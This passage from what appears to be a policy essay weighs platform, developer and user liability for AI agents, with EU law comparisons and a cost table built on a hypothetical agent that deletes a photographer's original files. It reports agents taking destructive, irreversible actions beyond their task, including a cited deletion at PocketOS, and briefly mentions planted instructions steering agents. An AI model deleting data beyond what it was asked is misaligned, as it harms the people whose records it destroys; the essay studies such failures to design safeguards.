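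| Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) | Banks and payment firms | Check most online payments with two independent factors | Has exemptions, and does not bind the shop |
| Digital Services Act | Services that host other people's content | Let people report illegal content, and act on the reports | No general duty to search for planted instructions |

PSD2 gives the best protection in Nora's case. If she lived in France, her bank would probably have asked her to approve the payment on her phone. The law ties that approval to a specific amount and payee, so she would have seen a price ten times higher than she expected. The EU already requires a confirmation that the agent should not be able to give, although the rule is meant to prevent fraud.

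The NIS2 Directive and the GDPR are less precise. They require "appropriate" security, which a host could interpret as surviving a fire or a break-in, not protecting customers from their own software. Railway's off-site copies served the first sort of purpose. But a regulator could reasonably publish guidance that deletions through a programming interface should be reversible for a few days. The EU may be able to create some platform duties this way without passing another law.

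### The case for platform duties

The most direct argument for such duties is that only the service can make its own deletions reversible or issue a token that cannot delete anything. Crane demanded safeguards of this kind after the PocketOS deletion, and Lù and colleagues want services to require the user's confirmation before destructive actions. The best reply is that customers can often protect themselves, as PocketOS could have done with a separate backup. That is a good answer when the customer is a business that understands the risk, but Nora cannot add an undo button to someone else's shop.

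Platform operators also have information that the agent may lack, such as whether a volume holds live data. They have a strong argument against a duty to detect mistakes, because they don't know what the user wanted and so can't tell a mistaken order from a correct one. That argument is weak against a duty to let people reverse mistakes, which doesn't require operators to judge anyone's intentions.

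A large platform can also protect millions of people with one change, whichever agent they use. Supporters of developer liability can argue that improving the few leading models would protect millions too, but a better model helps only the customers whose agents run on it. The two kinds of protection address different parts of the problem, so requiring one is not a reason to neglect the other.

### The case against

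The most practical objection to such duties is their cost to small sites. Schultze and colleagues warn about the work of maintaining tools for agents, which a family hotel could not manage. Lawmakers can exempt small operators, as Warner's draft does, but that leaves those operators' customers unprotected. It would be better to put some duties on the companies that supply small sites with hosting, booking and payment software.

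Platform duties could also strengthen the largest companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. People may also come to trust only the platforms that the law requires to be safe. Goodman quotes the scholars Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, who warn that shopping agents could themselves become "a new form of corporate power". A platform that runs its own agent might design safeguards that only this agent can use easily. Warner's rule that competitors must get functionally equivalent access is the best available reply, but Goodman notes that the EU has struggled to enforce similar rules against Apple and Meta.

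Another worry is that developers would take less care if services had to deal with developers' mistakes. Herbosch would put most of the liability on developers, and Rossini sees the biggest gaps in the law that covers them. This worry is a good reason not to make services pay for every mistake, but a much weaker reason to reject a duty to provide a particular safeguard, because the developer could still be liable for any losses that occur after the service has complied.

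A platform might also use its duties as a pretext for excluding agents. *Delegation Rights* warns of this, and Amazon's advertising income gives it a motive. Publishing the reasons for each refusal, as Warner proposes, helps. Duties that apply to every customer also help, because they give a platform no new excuse to turn agents away.

### Four designs applied to one deletion

Suppose Omar, a wedding photographer, keeps his pictures with an online storage service. He asks an agent to remove duplicates, but it deletes a folder of originals. He has no other copies and must refund $20,000 to his clients. If the service had no way to undo the deletion, a court would put 50% of the fault on the developer, which also built the agent, 40% on the service, and 10% on Omar.

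Lawmakers could handle this in at least four ways. The amounts apply only if lawmakers also remove the contract limits and the rule on purely financial loss, which would otherwise leave Omar with little or nothing.

| Design | The service erases the photos immediately | The service offers undo, but Omar notices too late |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safeguards above a size threshold | A large service risks a fine, but Omar gets nothing from this rule | Omar gets nothing from this rule |
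| Safe harbour for services that comply | The service may owe Omar $8,000 | The service owes nothing |
| Liability shared by fault | The developer owes $10,000 and the service $8,000 | The developer and Omar divide the loss |
| Developer liability with a right to recover | The developer pays $18,000 and can recover $8,000 from the service | The developer pays all but Omar's share and recovers nothing |

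Minimum safeguards can prevent a loss, an advantage that the table doesn't show. If Omar notices in time, he can restore the folder, and there is no loss to dispute. The service also knows in advance what it must build. But the law can list only safeguards that people already understand, and a threshold of 50 million customers would leave out most storage services. It would also have left out Railway, which sells hosting to software developers and not mainly to consumers.

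A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a published standard. Warner's draft offers agent providers a weaker version, in which the FTC must presume that an agent certified by a recognised body meets its duties unless someone proves otherwise. Lawmakers could offer services something similar, and small services could then decide whether compliance was worth the cost. However, a safe harbour appeals only to companies that face significant liability, so a host whose contract limits its liability to a few dollars would gain almost nothing by complying.

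Sharing liability by fault is the most flexible design, since a court can expect more from a large company than from a family business. It also covers safeguards that no one thought to list. But Omar must sue, pay experts and prove how much each company contributed to his loss. If only one person in ten brings such a case, the service can expect to pay $800 for each loss like Omar's instead of $8,000, and it may decide that an undo feature is not worth building.

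Making the developer liable, with a right to recover from the service, is easier for Omar because he makes one claim and the companies settle the rest between themselves. The EU's new product liability rules work similarly for the harms they cover. Suppose eight in ten people claim because the process is simpler, and the developer always pursues the service for its share. The service can then expect to pay $6,400 per loss, which gives it much more reason to build the safeguard. The developer also has the records and lawyers that Omar lacks, and it may see many claims involving the same service.

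The law should invalidate waivers of this right, because a large platform could otherwise make developers waive it as a condition of using its interface. Omar also needs a solvent company to pay him. The AI LEAD Act's approach to deployers could help here by letting an agent provider leave the case only if the model developer was available and able to pay.

The designs can work together. A short list of minimum safeguards suits deletion delays and protection against duplicate charges, because both are cheap and well understood. Developer liability with a right to recover suits the rest, because it compensates people without requiring lawmakers to predict every failure. Neither design would retrieve a photograph that an agent had sent to a stranger, so developers would still need to train agents to resist planted instructions.

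Whether a company must provide the minimum safeguards should depend on more than how many consumers it has. NIS2 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, a much lower limit than Warner's. But even a small host can hold the only copy of many businesses' records. It would make more sense to require deletion delays from any company that sells storage and lets software delete the stored data, and to give the smallest companies more time to comply.
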